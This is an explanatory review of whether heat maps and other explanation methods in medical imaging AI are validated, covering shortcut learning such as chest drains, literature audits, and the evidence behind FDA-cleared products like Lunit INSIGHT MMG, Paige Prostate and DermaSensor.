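# How Explanation Methods Enter Clinical Imaging AI Without Being Validated

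## What is an AI explanation in medical imaging, and what would it mean to validate one?

Hospitals use software to read chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of moles and scanned slices of tissue. The software uses a model, a program that has learned from labeled examples to turn an image into a prediction such as "pneumonia: 82 percent". It often also displays an explanation, which is meant to convey why the model made that prediction. The best-known form is the heat map, a colored overlay that marks some parts of the image as more important than others. Researchers publish heat maps and vendors build them into products, commonly arguing that a doctor who can inspect the model's reasons will catch its mistakes. This argument assumes that the heat map shows the model's reasons, which is a factual claim that people can test.

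### From picture to score

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of brightness values and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. The last layer produces one score per disease, and the software flags the image when a score passes a threshold. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many thousands of labeled images until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

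DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, has about eight million of these weights. Reading them all would tell you almost nothing about why one patient got a high score, because no single weight stands for "rib" or "air outside the lung". Training spreads each pattern over many weights, and each weight contributes to many patterns. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), compares the bare score to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%".

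### What explanations look like

A saliency map is a heat map that software computes from a trained model to show which pixels or regions influenced one prediction. On a chest X-ray it typically appears as a red patch over part of a lung, fading through yellow into blue. The most widely used method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal gradients to estimate which regions raised the score.

Attention maps are most common in pathology. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into thousands of tiles. The model assigns each tile a weight, then combines the weighted tiles into a score. The attention map colors the tiles by weight, showing a few high-weight areas in red against the pink and purple tissue.

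A concept-based explanation describes in words what a model found in an image. For a photograph of a mole, it might list features that dermatologists already have names for, noting that an irregular pigment network is present and a blue-white veil is absent. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, write a rationale in full sentences. Durak and colleagues caution that such a rationale may describe plausible reasoning that played no part in producing the answer.

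Most saliency maps are post hoc explanations, computed after a model has been trained for accuracy alone. The alternative is to build a model that calculates its score from something a person can inspect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, AsymMirai, which approximates the predictions of an opaque breast-cancer risk model using an explicit measure of local differences between the left and right breast. A radiologist can look at that measure and know that it was used to calculate the score. A post hoc map offers no such guarantee, because the model produces its score without the map.

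### The classifier that found the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. X-rays taken after treatment therefore show a drain, and a model trained to predict the label "pneumothorax" can do well by detecting the tube. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez et al., 2022) gives other examples, including pen marks beside skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19.

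*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is the standard account of the drain problem. The model was a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from written reports. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed very often had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the test cases for drains, and the team measured the area under the curve (AUC) separately for cases with and without them. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

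The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. Any patients who could benefit from a warning were among the other 20 percent. The team called the general problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a label covers several distinct groups of patients and the average hides the model's poor performance on one of them.

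A gap in accuracy is indirect evidence, since drained cases might be easier for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later provided stronger evidence by studying a pneumothorax classifier that performed differently on men and women in another public collection, CheXpert. When the paper balanced the data so that drains were equally common throughout, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant, which suggests that drains caused much of it.

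Newer models may also use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and reported an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. The small gap is only weak evidence that the model ignores drains. The drain group included 10,494 X-rays without pneumothorax, and because every X-ray in that group was supposed to show a drain, the drain could not help the model tell which ones showed pneumothorax. The drain labels for healthy lungs were also unreliable. Of the five images the researchers inspected, three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

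A heat map could look correct even for the classifier that relied on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, because the drain sits on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung. A teaching X-ray from Radiology Masterclass' *Chest drain* shows a drain with its tip in the upper chest and a sliver of air still present. The Grad-CAM maps that Qiu (2026) computed in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* start as grids of seven by seven cells, so on a film 35 centimeters wide each cell covers about five centimeters of chest, and the tube and air can easily share a cell. A radiologist who saw the correct side highlighted might accept the map without noticing that the classifier was relying on the drain. It took an audit of the classifier's errors to find this fault.

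### A detection box is something else

Some software draws a box or an outline around a suspected abnormality. On screen, this is easy to mistake for a heat map, but the two can be wrong for different reasons.

A detection model learns from images on which experts have marked the disease. To detect a pneumothorax, for example, it draws a box on the X-ray where it predicts the air is. A radiologist can mark the same X-ray independently, and a tester can score the match, for instance by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. If the model's box misses the air, the model has made an ordinary prediction error.

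A saliency map usually comes from a classifier trained without location labels. The map is supposed to show why the classifier gave its score, so validating it requires evidence of what the classifier relied on. A radiologist's outline of the abnormality doesn't provide that evidence. For example, if a pneumothorax classifier relied on the chest drain, a correct saliency map would mark the drain and miss the air around the lung.

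Training on marked locations can also make a model rely less on shortcuts. The European Society of Radiology's summary of *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports that such training reduced the influence of chest tubes on a pneumothorax algorithm. But an accurately placed box does not show which image features led the model to draw it. A detector could mark the air accurately even if its confidence score depended heavily on the tube beside it.

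### Four claims, four tests

A vendor who displays a heat map beside a pneumothorax score may be making any of four claims for it.

One claim is that the map is faithful, meaning it shows what actually drove the score. Testing this requires experimenting on the model. The most direct test is to paint the drain out of the X-ray and run the classifier again. If the score collapses, a faithful map must have marked the drain. *RoentMod* (2025) does this kind of test with a program that generates modified chest X-rays, and notes that finding shortcuts through heat maps requires experts to look through large sets of them by hand. When nobody suspects a particular object, testers can cover pixels in the map's ranked order and record how fast the score falls. A check that takes less work is to replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the map, which should change completely.

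None of these tests is conclusive. An X-ray with a gray hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall partly because of the hole itself, not because of what it covered. A map that changes when the model's weights change depends on the model in some way, but it may not show what drove the score.

Another claim is that the map agrees with an expert's reading of the anatomy. Localization measures how well the map matches the region an expert marked as diseased. A common test, the pointing game, counts how often the map's highest-valued pixel falls inside the expert's outline. Plausibility is a looser standard, the degree to which the explanation looks right to an expert. Both compare the map with human judgment, without reference to the model. They can also be too easy to satisfy. Qiu took the boxes derived from one kind of saliency map, kept their size and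 moved them to a fixed position. For an enlarged heart, the fixed box met a lenient overlap criterion every time, because hearts are always in about the same place. Healthy patients have no diseased region for the map to match. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), breast MRI maps from different methods mostly converge on the lesion in a malignant case but scatter differently when there is no lesion.

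The vendor may also claim that the explanation is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the image or the training run changes in trivial ways. A tester can check this by shifting or flipping the X-ray, or by retraining the model from a different random start, and then comparing the maps.

The last claim, and presumably the one buyers care about most, is that the explanation improves the user's decisions. Testing it takes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians read similar cases with and without the tool. To isolate the explanation's effect, one group has to see the prediction alone and another the prediction with its map. An explanation could also make decisions worse, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and a persuasive picture may strengthen it. Pesapane and colleagues found no reader studies among the 14 papers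 on explainable mammography in their review.

### Passing one test does not carry over

The drain classifier already illustrates several of the combinations. A map that highlights the tube in every version of the image is stable, even though the classifier is relying on the wrong feature. A sharp map that traces the tube is faithful but looks wrong, and a developer looking for shortcuts would want to see it. A blurred map over the whole upper lung looks right but explains little. Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful map more worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

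A map can be useful even if it is unfaithful to the model. Suppose the overlay draws a radiologist's eye to a rim of air, but the model's score came from the drain. Patients could benefit and a reader study could come out positive, even though the map was wrong about what the model used. Pesapane and colleagues rank the evidence for explanations in tiers, from looking plausible up to helping readers. That order is sensible as a measure of how close the evidence is to clinical use, but meeting the top tier does not imply meeting the ones below it.

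Measurements support the distinction between a heat map that locates the tumor and one that is faithful to the classifier. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumor classifier with and without an added objective that rewards heat maps for moving along with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The added objective raised the share of cases in which the hottest pixel fell inside the tumor from 27 to 36 percent. Three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore parts of the image, gave mixed results: one favored the new model (0.78 against 0.73), one favored the old (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better) and one was level at 0.57. The study covers one dataset and one random start, so these small differences mean little alone. It also reported no measurement of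 stability, which the added objective rewards. Qiu found a clearer trade-off among three ways to produce a map. The one whose boxes overlapped best with the radiologists' was the least faithful to the classifier.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two chest X-ray models at their training hospital and at sites in California and Hanoi. The Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weights check. But on a benchmark from the California hospital, the hottest pixel fell inside the finding in at most 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists. In the training hospital's images, one model's hottest pixel never fell on a pneumothorax. Adding a map-based measure to the model's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting wrong predictions by more than 0.011.

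That last result is based only on how concentrated the map was inside the chest, so a map fixed on a chest drain would also score well. A radiologist looking at the same map might or might not notice more than this measure captures.

Explanation maps can pass validation tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested maps in three ways: their overlap with marked boxes compared with displaced ones, their agreement with radiologists' outlines, and the effect on the output of covering each patch of the image. Every medical vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test, while the ordinary X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three.

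### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation is a step in building a model. Developers set aside some training data and use it to choose settings, such as when to stop training. Akter and colleagues reserved about a tenth of their training data for "validation" in this sense, which does not establish that the finished model, let alone its heat map, is fit for clinical use.

Regulators use "validation" in a different sense. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for the American market, takes its definition from the device regulations in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). There, validation means confirming with objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". In February 2026, the FDA largely replaced the regulation containing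 this wording with an international quality standard whose requirements it calls substantially similar. The draft guidance also asks manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning. The guidance is not binding and is still a draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming twelve months.

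From here on, "validation" has its regulatory meaning. In this sense, a heat map can be validated only for a specific use, which developers can easily miss. If the pneumothorax overlay is meant to direct a radiologist's eye to the air, the evidence has to show that it marks the air in patients with and without chest drains. If it is meant to let the radiologist recognize when the score came from the drain, the evidence has to show that radiologists who see the map recognize those cases.

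## How often do researchers check the explanations they publish?

Several teams have counted how many published papers with an explanation also report some evidence for it. The largest count, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), covers 371 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied an explanation method to CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography or other radiologic images of cancer. It found some validation of the explanation in 193 studies (52 percent) and none in the other 178.

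### What counted as a check in radiology

Those 193 studies had to meet only a low standard. The reviewers appear to have given credit for any evaluation of the explanations, even if it was not described as validation. They also excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, which left out some of the least careful work. Both choices raise the 52 percent figure. However, the reviewers searched only PubMed and Scopus and acknowledge that they may have missed computer science papers.

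The most common check was expert or user judgment, used in 104 studies. Another 74 combined methods, usually expert feedback plus something else. Eight compared the explanation with clinical or biological knowledge, and ten relied on quantitative metrics alone. A few studies fall into more than one group. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that most of the metrics in the quantitative group, such as AUC, measured the quality of the predictions, and a classifier with an excellent AUC can still produce a worthless heat map. Even if every mixed-method study is included, at most 84 of the 371 studies evaluated the explanation quantitatively, and presumably far fewer measured its faithfulness.

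The rates differed by type of scan, according to an analysis of a subset of the studies:

| Type of scan | Any validation of the explanation | Validation by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Ultrasound | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| CT | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| MRI | 43.1% | 25.5% |

The choice of explanation method may account for some of this gap. About 36 percent of the CT studies used SHAP, compared with about 7 percent of the mammography studies. About 42 percent of the mammography studies used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap over the image. SHAP scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and in cancer imaging those features are often texture measurements computed from the tumor. A radiologist can see whether a heatmap covers the mass on a mammogram, but few could judge whether a texture measurement is ranked correctly. Fewer than a third of the SHAP studies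 included an expert check, which is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

Outsiders could rarely check the explanations themselves, because only 65 of the 371 teams shared code. The share rose slowly, from 15.8 percent of studies up to 2023 to 19 percent in 2024. Testing an explanation can involve editing an image, for example by removing a chest drain from an X-ray, and rerunning the classifier, which outsiders can't do if they don't have it. Meanwhile, the share of studies reporting that the model was at least partly built into a clinical decision-support system grew from 6.4 to 17 percent.

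The mammography review by Pesapane and colleagues gives a somewhat better picture. Nine of its 14 studies measured the explanation, seven on their own data and two on data from elsewhere, while the other five offered only visual plausibility. But the sample is narrow. The search found just 54 records and the reviewers excluded conference papers, whereas Fotopoulos and colleagues counted 46 mammography studies over a shorter period.

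Several of the nine studies scored how well a map matched boxes or outlines of the lesion. Others checked whether an explanation was consistent over time, or whether a simpler model's output correlated with that of the opaque model it was meant to approximate. As the review describes them, none of the nine altered the highlighted part of the image to see whether the model's score changed. In one of the two studies with outside data, the highlighted regions stayed on relevant parts of the lesion at new hospitals even where the model's accuracy on some subtasks fell, so a plausible-looking explanation at a new site does not guarantee that the predictions are still accurate.

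### Dermatology and pathology

Dermatology has two audits, both now a few years old. *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition* (Hauser, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 37 studies published between January 2017 and October 2021. In 19, the researchers simply applied an existing explanation method to their own classifier. Four proposed or improved a method, and 14 addressed a specific question such as how to detect bias. Only three of the 37 measured how people performed and how confident they felt when they used a system with explanations.

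Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, reviewed 42 studies of dermoscopic images (photographs taken through a skin magnifier) from 2020 to 2023. They judged the use of explanations superficial in 23. Eighteen of those only showed a map to confirm that the classifier was focusing on the lesion. Nine of the 42 studies reported a quantitative metric for the explanation, most commonly how much of the map fell inside the lesion's outline, which measures localization. The two audits overlap in time and used different criteria, so they can't establish a trend. In both, about half of the studies did little more than display an explanation.

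The evidence for pathology is more qualitative. *Integrating Explainable Artificial Intelligence into Histopathological Risk Assessment*, a 2026 preprint, identified 47 studies that used explanations in assessing cancer from tissue images, mostly Grad-CAM and its forerunner CAM. It also pooled nine studies into an AUC of 0.962, but that figure measures how well the models classified, not whether their explanations were right. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies and call the field's validation "ad hoc". In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write that researchers widely use heat maps to validate slide-reading models, yet the validity of the maps themselves "has barely been investigated".

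Tests with pathologists also seem to be scarce. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer grading, reports that experts had evaluated explanations of images only rarely and for very specific uses. As late as June 2026, da Silva presented the comparison of four methods in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* as the first rigorous quantitative framework of its kind in digital pathology. That claim is doubtful, because Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues had published an evaluation framework three months earlier, but it suggests that such comparisons were not yet routine.

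### What an expert's approval tests

"Expert validation" usually means that researchers show clinicians some explanations and ask whether they look reasonable. Fotopoulos and colleagues describe interviews, surveys and usability tests, most of which went no further. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists scored maps from five methods on 100 melanoma images, using three standard warning signs (asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven color). Scoring against named criteria is more careful than asking for a general impression, but all 100 images showed melanomas, so the scores don't show how convincing the maps would look on harmless moles.

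Even a careful expert rating study doesn't involve the model. The dermatologist sees a photograph and a colored overlay, and would presumably give the same score if the overlay came from a different classifier or from a student asked to color in the suspicious area. A rating that doesn't depend on the model can't be evidence of what the model used. Agreement between experts and a map therefore tests whether the map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model, however many experts take part.

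Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction in pathology between "causal validity", established by altering the image, and "causability", assessed through expert agreement.

Relying on expert approval can also lead researchers to choose the wrong map. If a team tries several methods on a classifier that relies on chest drains and publishes the map its radiologist likes best, it will probably discard the map that showed the drain. The risk is greater when researchers judge the maps themselves, because they also choose which examples to print.

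Expert review is still a sensible first test if the map is only supposed to direct a reader's eye to the disease. An expert who notices that a map highlights a ruler may also have found a real shortcut the model uses, but only if the map is faithful, which researchers have to establish separately.

### A skin-cancer paper from 2026

*Interpretable Skin Cancer Identification Using a Hybrid Deep Learning and XAI Framework* (Sonune, Udaya Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of how a plausibility check can come to look like a stronger test. The researchers used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes. Three networks already trained on general photographs turned each image into a list of numbers, and six conventional classifiers learned to diagnose from those lists, giving 18 combinations. The best combination was 90.88 percent accurate.

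The team explained its model's predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion sensitivity. LIME changes small segments of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Occlusion sensitivity masks one area at a time and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. The team considered a prediction more interpretable when all three methods pointed to overlapping parts of the lesion. In its methods section, the team goes further and treats this agreement as a reason to be more confident that the model focuses on clinically relevant structures.

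Occlusion tests the model by altering the image, so a Grad-CAM map that matches the occlusion result has passed a rough test of faithfulness on that image. But the lesion usually sits in the middle of a dermoscopic photograph, and methods that favor the middle will overlap whether or not they reflect what the model uses. Qiu's fixed box appeared to find enlarged hearts for the same reason. The paper also shows only a few sample images and gives no score for the overlap.

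Grad-CAM needs the gradient of the final score, and in the best combination that score came from a support vector machine, a separate classifier placed after the network. The paper also doesn't explain how the team carried the gradient from the classifier back to the network, so readers can't tell whether the Grad-CAM maps relate to the skin diagnosis at all. The figure captions identify the network as EfficientNet-B3, but the text describes EfficientNet-B4.

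Sonune and colleagues acknowledge that they had no dermatologists' outlines to compare with the maps and that agreement among the three methods does not imply clinically correct behavior. They call the maps "qualitative support for visual plausibility and not clinical validation". The abstract omits this warning and reports that the most successful models "concentrated mostly on lesion-specific areas". For future work, they propose checks including ratings by dermatologists, overlap with expert outlines and the pointing game. These would improve the evidence on plausibility and localization but would not test faithfulness.

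Comparing explanation methods is more informative when they disagree. If two maps are meant to answer the same question but mark different places, at least one of them is wrong, whereas maps that agree may share a bias. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compared explanations of a melanoma classifier on the assumption that accurate methods should give similar results, and found that the results differed.

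### Why the tests are missing

The reviewers audited published papers and did not ask authors why they had skipped a test, so claims about motive are partly guesswork.

Convenience is the best-supported explanation for the popularity of post hoc methods. Fotopoulos and colleagues found these methods in 305 of their 371 studies and attribute this largely to how easily researchers can add them to many kinds of model. Pesapane and colleagues report that researchers often chose Grad-CAM and its variants because they work on existing classifiers with "minimal engineering overhead". With open-source software, researchers can produce a saliency map from a trained network in a few lines of code.

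Testing can take much more work, especially in pathology. Innani and colleagues note that some masking-based methods require thousands of model runs for a single slide. A faithfulness test that removes parts of a slide one after another can also need many runs. Convenience explains why maps are so common, but it doesn't explain as well why researchers omit the tests that need less computation.

The lack of a ground truth also makes explanations hard to check. A biopsy can settle whether a tumor was malignant, but there is no reference standard for why a network made its prediction. Pesapane and colleagues explain why a radiologist's box is a poor substitute in mammography. Some signs of cancer, such as a distortion of the breast's normal structure, have no clear edge. Tissue outside any box may also be relevant to a model that predicts cancer several years ahead. Nobody has shown how much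 this difficulty discourages researchers from testing, and it is only a partial excuse, because some tests, such as the random-weights check, need no ground truth.

Timing probably also affects whether researchers check their explanations. Fotopoulos and colleagues report that teams typically added explanations after they had finished developing and validating the model, and rarely changed the model in response to checks of the explanations. An author at that stage has little to gain from a test that might go badly, though this incentive is conjecture.

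The effect of outside pressure is harder to judge. *Deep Learning for Skin Melanocytic Tumors in Whole-Slide Images*, a 2022 review, found heat maps in 42.9 percent of the studies it covered and described explainability as a requirement for clinical use. It added that understanding a diagnosis can help convince a pathologist that the diagnosis is legitimate. Such advice gives researchers a reason to include a heat map whether or not it is accurate. By contrast, Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended.

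Fotopoulos and colleagues present the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) as one of several guidelines that could improve matters if more researchers adopted them. On their view, checklists would help rather than add to the pressure. Journal referees may well ask for heat maps and then accept them untested, but the audits contain no data on this.

Researchers may also leave heat maps untested because they use them to test the classifier and don't think of the maps themselves as needing a test. The 18 dermoscopy studies that displayed a map to confirm that the classifier relied on the lesion used it this way, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe the same habit in pathology. But if a map would have covered the lesion no matter what the classifier relied on, it could not have revealed that the classifier was relying on something else.

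## What explanations do marketed products show, and what evidence supports them?

Many AI products on the market offer no explanation. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 AI products that help clinicians interpret medical images. Some products were cleared more than once because their manufacturers had updated them. The products fall into five types, which differ in when the clinician sees the output and what appears on the screen.

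| Type of product | What it does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves suspicious scans up the reading queue | A flag on the case, with no marks on the image |
| Detection | Points out possible lesions | Marks on the image |
| Diagnosis | Helps the clinician judge how suspicious a case or lesion is | A score or category |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | Marks with a score or category |
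| Autonomous | Interprets the image without a clinician | A result |

Of the 104 products, 59 percent were triage tools and 19 percent were detection tools. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools. They flag which scan a radiologist should open first, and the radiologist then has to find the bleed. Several studies suggest that such tools can speed up reading and improve outcomes for patients whose scans are prioritized. But the FDA has had to remind hospitals that triage software for blocked brain arteries can't rule out a blockage.

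The most common kind of explanation in this count was "none", largely because so many of the products were triage tools. The triage category excludes marks on the image, so the lack of a heat map does not necessarily mean the manufacturer was careless. Most products that did offer an explanation showed a location, using a box, heat map or similar mark. Five described a finding in words, such as "round", and five gave a measurement, such as a diameter of two centimeters. One displayed similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual image, which is an edited version of the patient's scan that would change the prediction.

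The count treated any output supporting the main prediction as an explanation. It also grouped boxes with heat maps, so we can't tell from it how many products display a saliency map. Most of these outputs are further predictions about the patient. A radiologist can measure a nodule to check whether it is two centimeters wide, but a correct measurement doesn't explain why the model called the nodule suspicious.

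Two later counts of devices do not update these findings, because neither recorded what the products display. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) sorted devices by specialty and route to market, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for clinical trials.

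Users may still mistake the location that software marks on an image for the reason behind its answer. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study from November 2026, radiologists ranked the heat map and the confidence level as the most essential things for chest X-ray software to show. One said the map boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". Another wanted the software to explain how it reached its answer, which suggests she did not think a map was enough.

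### Reaching the market by resemblance

Most AI devices enter the American market because they resemble something already on it. Alshahrani found 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, and 96.2 percent of them came through the 510(k) route. In this route, the manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

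A new kind of device has no predicate, so if it carries low to moderate risk, its manufacturer can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to create a category for it. Later products of the same type can then use the 510(k) route, as the FDA noted when it authorized the pathology product Paige Prostate (reported in Imaging Technology News). Alshahrani counted 40 De Novo grants, 22 of which created categories that later received a total of 181 clearances. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, and only 21 entries on the list were approved this way.

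Manufacturers still submit test results under 510(k), but the results need only show that the device matches its predicate. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one generation of devices to the next. Kim (2026) goes further, arguing in a law article that substantial equivalence is fundamentally unsuited to AI. The same gaps could arise with explanations. If an early product displays a heat map that nobody has tested for faithfulness, reviewers have no obvious new question to ask about a successor with a similar heat map.

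### A heat map for mammograms

The predicate device can be an earlier version of the same product. Lunit INSIGHT MMG marks suspicious areas of a mammogram with a heat map and gives each breast an abnormality score. Under its instructions, radiologists should finish their own reading before they look at the heat map or the score.

In April, the FDA (2026) cleared a version whose main change was an updated AI model. Lunit had tested the new model on 2,412 mammograms from 28 American imaging centers. Expert radiologists with access to biopsy reports had decided which cases were cancer and marked where the tumors were. The model's AUC was 0.910.

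Lunit also tested the map's localization with two stricter versions of the AUC, which ordinarily ignores where the map points. The AUC fell to 0.873 when the test used the map's highest point, and to 0.817 when it used the overlap between the map and the experts' marks.

These results support the claim that the map usually finds the cancer, but they don't establish what produced the score. Lunit's public summary describes no test of whether the score changes when the highlighted tissue is altered, or whether the map stays the same after trivial changes to the image.

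The comparison with the older version is also puzzling. Lunit aimed for the lower end of the confidence interval around the AUC to exceed 0.903. That is the 2021 version's AUC according to Innolitics, a company that reproduces FDA device records on its website. The interval ran from 0.896 to 0.925, yet the summary concludes that the product met its goal.

The summary reports no new reader study, which is the more important gap for the heat map. Lunit ran one for the 2021 clearance, but those radiologists saw maps from the older model. Two models with similar AUCs can highlight different parts of an image and be wrong on different patients.

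### One mark on a prostate slide

Paige Prostate checks scanned slides of prostate biopsies for cancer. The pathologist first examines the slide and decides on a diagnosis, then switches the software on. It labels the slide suspicious or not suspicious for cancer. On a suspicious slide, it also marks the single spot with the highest probability of cancer. On other slides, it displays a message that no area of interest is available.

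NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2023), a briefing from the body that advises England's health service on new treatments and technology, explains that the software learned from whole slides and their diagnostic reports. Although its mark looks like a detector's output, the software did not learn from outlined tumors, so its training was closer to that of the models behind attention maps. The mark necessarily shows what drove the slide's label if that label depends only on the most suspicious spot, but it shows only some of what drove the label if the model combines evidence from many parts of the slide.

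Paige tested the mark separately and fairly thoroughly. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, three pathologists outlined cancer on the test images without knowing where the software had placed its marks. The software labeled 302 of 311 cancer slides as suspicious, and in 294 of those the mark fell within a preset distance of the outlined cancer. Paige also rescanned 19 cancer slides on different machines. The mark was in the right place in 56 of 57 scans from one machine and 53 of 55 in a comparison of three machines. Few of the published papers in the audits have evidence this good on localization and stability.

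The test of the mark included only slides that the software had labeled correctly, so it left out the 25 of 417 benign slides that the software wrongly called suspicious. The summary attributes these errors to blurred scans, pen marks and other artifacts. The mark might be especially useful on such slides, because a pathologist who saw it on ink could dismiss the warning at once. A mark on healthy but unusual glands might instead persuade the pathologist that the warning was correct. The published results don't show how often either happened.

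The FDA's decision also relied on a reader study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slides. With the software, the share of cancers they recognized rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Their accuracy on benign slides rose by 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. The improvement in cancer detection varied widely. One general pathologist went from finding 73 percent of the cancers to 97 percent, while a prostate specialist went from 93.6 to 94.2 percent.

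### A score for skin lesions

DermaSensor, the best-documented recent product in dermatology, is a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and measures how the tissue scatters it. It doesn't use photographs. This market has been difficult for two older devices. *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*, an article hosted on DermaSensor's website, reports that MelaFind left the market partly because it correctly cleared only 10 percent of harmless lesions. Nevisense, which measures electrical impedance, cleared 34 percent and was still on sale in 2024.

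DermaSensor is for primary care doctors who already suspect skin cancer and are deciding whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. It displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". With "Investigate Further", it also gives a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion's signal resembles those from malignant lesions. Whether this score counts as an explanation is debatable. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2026 framework for testing explanation features, counts confidence ratings as a form of explanation, but a doctor can't tell from a score of 8 what about the lesion was suspicious.

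The main study covered 1,579 biopsied lesions. The device flagged 95.5 percent of the high-risk lesions, compared with 83.0 percent for the primary care doctors, according to the FDA's summary on Innolitics. It also raised more false alarms, correctly clearing only 20.7 percent of harmless lesions, compared with 54.2 percent for the doctors. Roughly five in six of the 1,288 lesions it flagged were harmless, so a doctor has good reason to want a score that separates the more worrying ones.

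DermaSensor tested the score separately from the yes-or-no result. Higher scores were associated with a higher chance of cancer. Of the 202 lesions that scored 1, for instance, only 13 were high-risk. However, repeated scans of the same lesion often gave different scores. In a repeatability study of 64 lesions, agreement between scans was below 37.5 percent for scores of 1 to 8, 50 percent for a score of 9, and 62.5 percent for a score of 10. The FDA called this repeatability low but accepted it because of the clinical results, and noted that the labeling includes it.

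In a June 2026 brochure for clinicians, DermaSensor (2026) presents the score under the heading "Objective, Quantitative Output". A score can be objective in that no person assigns it and still change when the doctor rescans the same mole. The brochure also links the light signals to features that pathologists look for, such as the size of cell nuclei. This link is a reason to think the method could work, but a doctor can't determine from it which of those features, if any, produced a particular patient's score.

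### Why a reader study of the whole product isn't enough

A reader study of a whole product is a sensible test for a hospital deciding whether to buy it. The study can't show what the explanation contributed, because clinicians see the explanation together with the product's other outputs.

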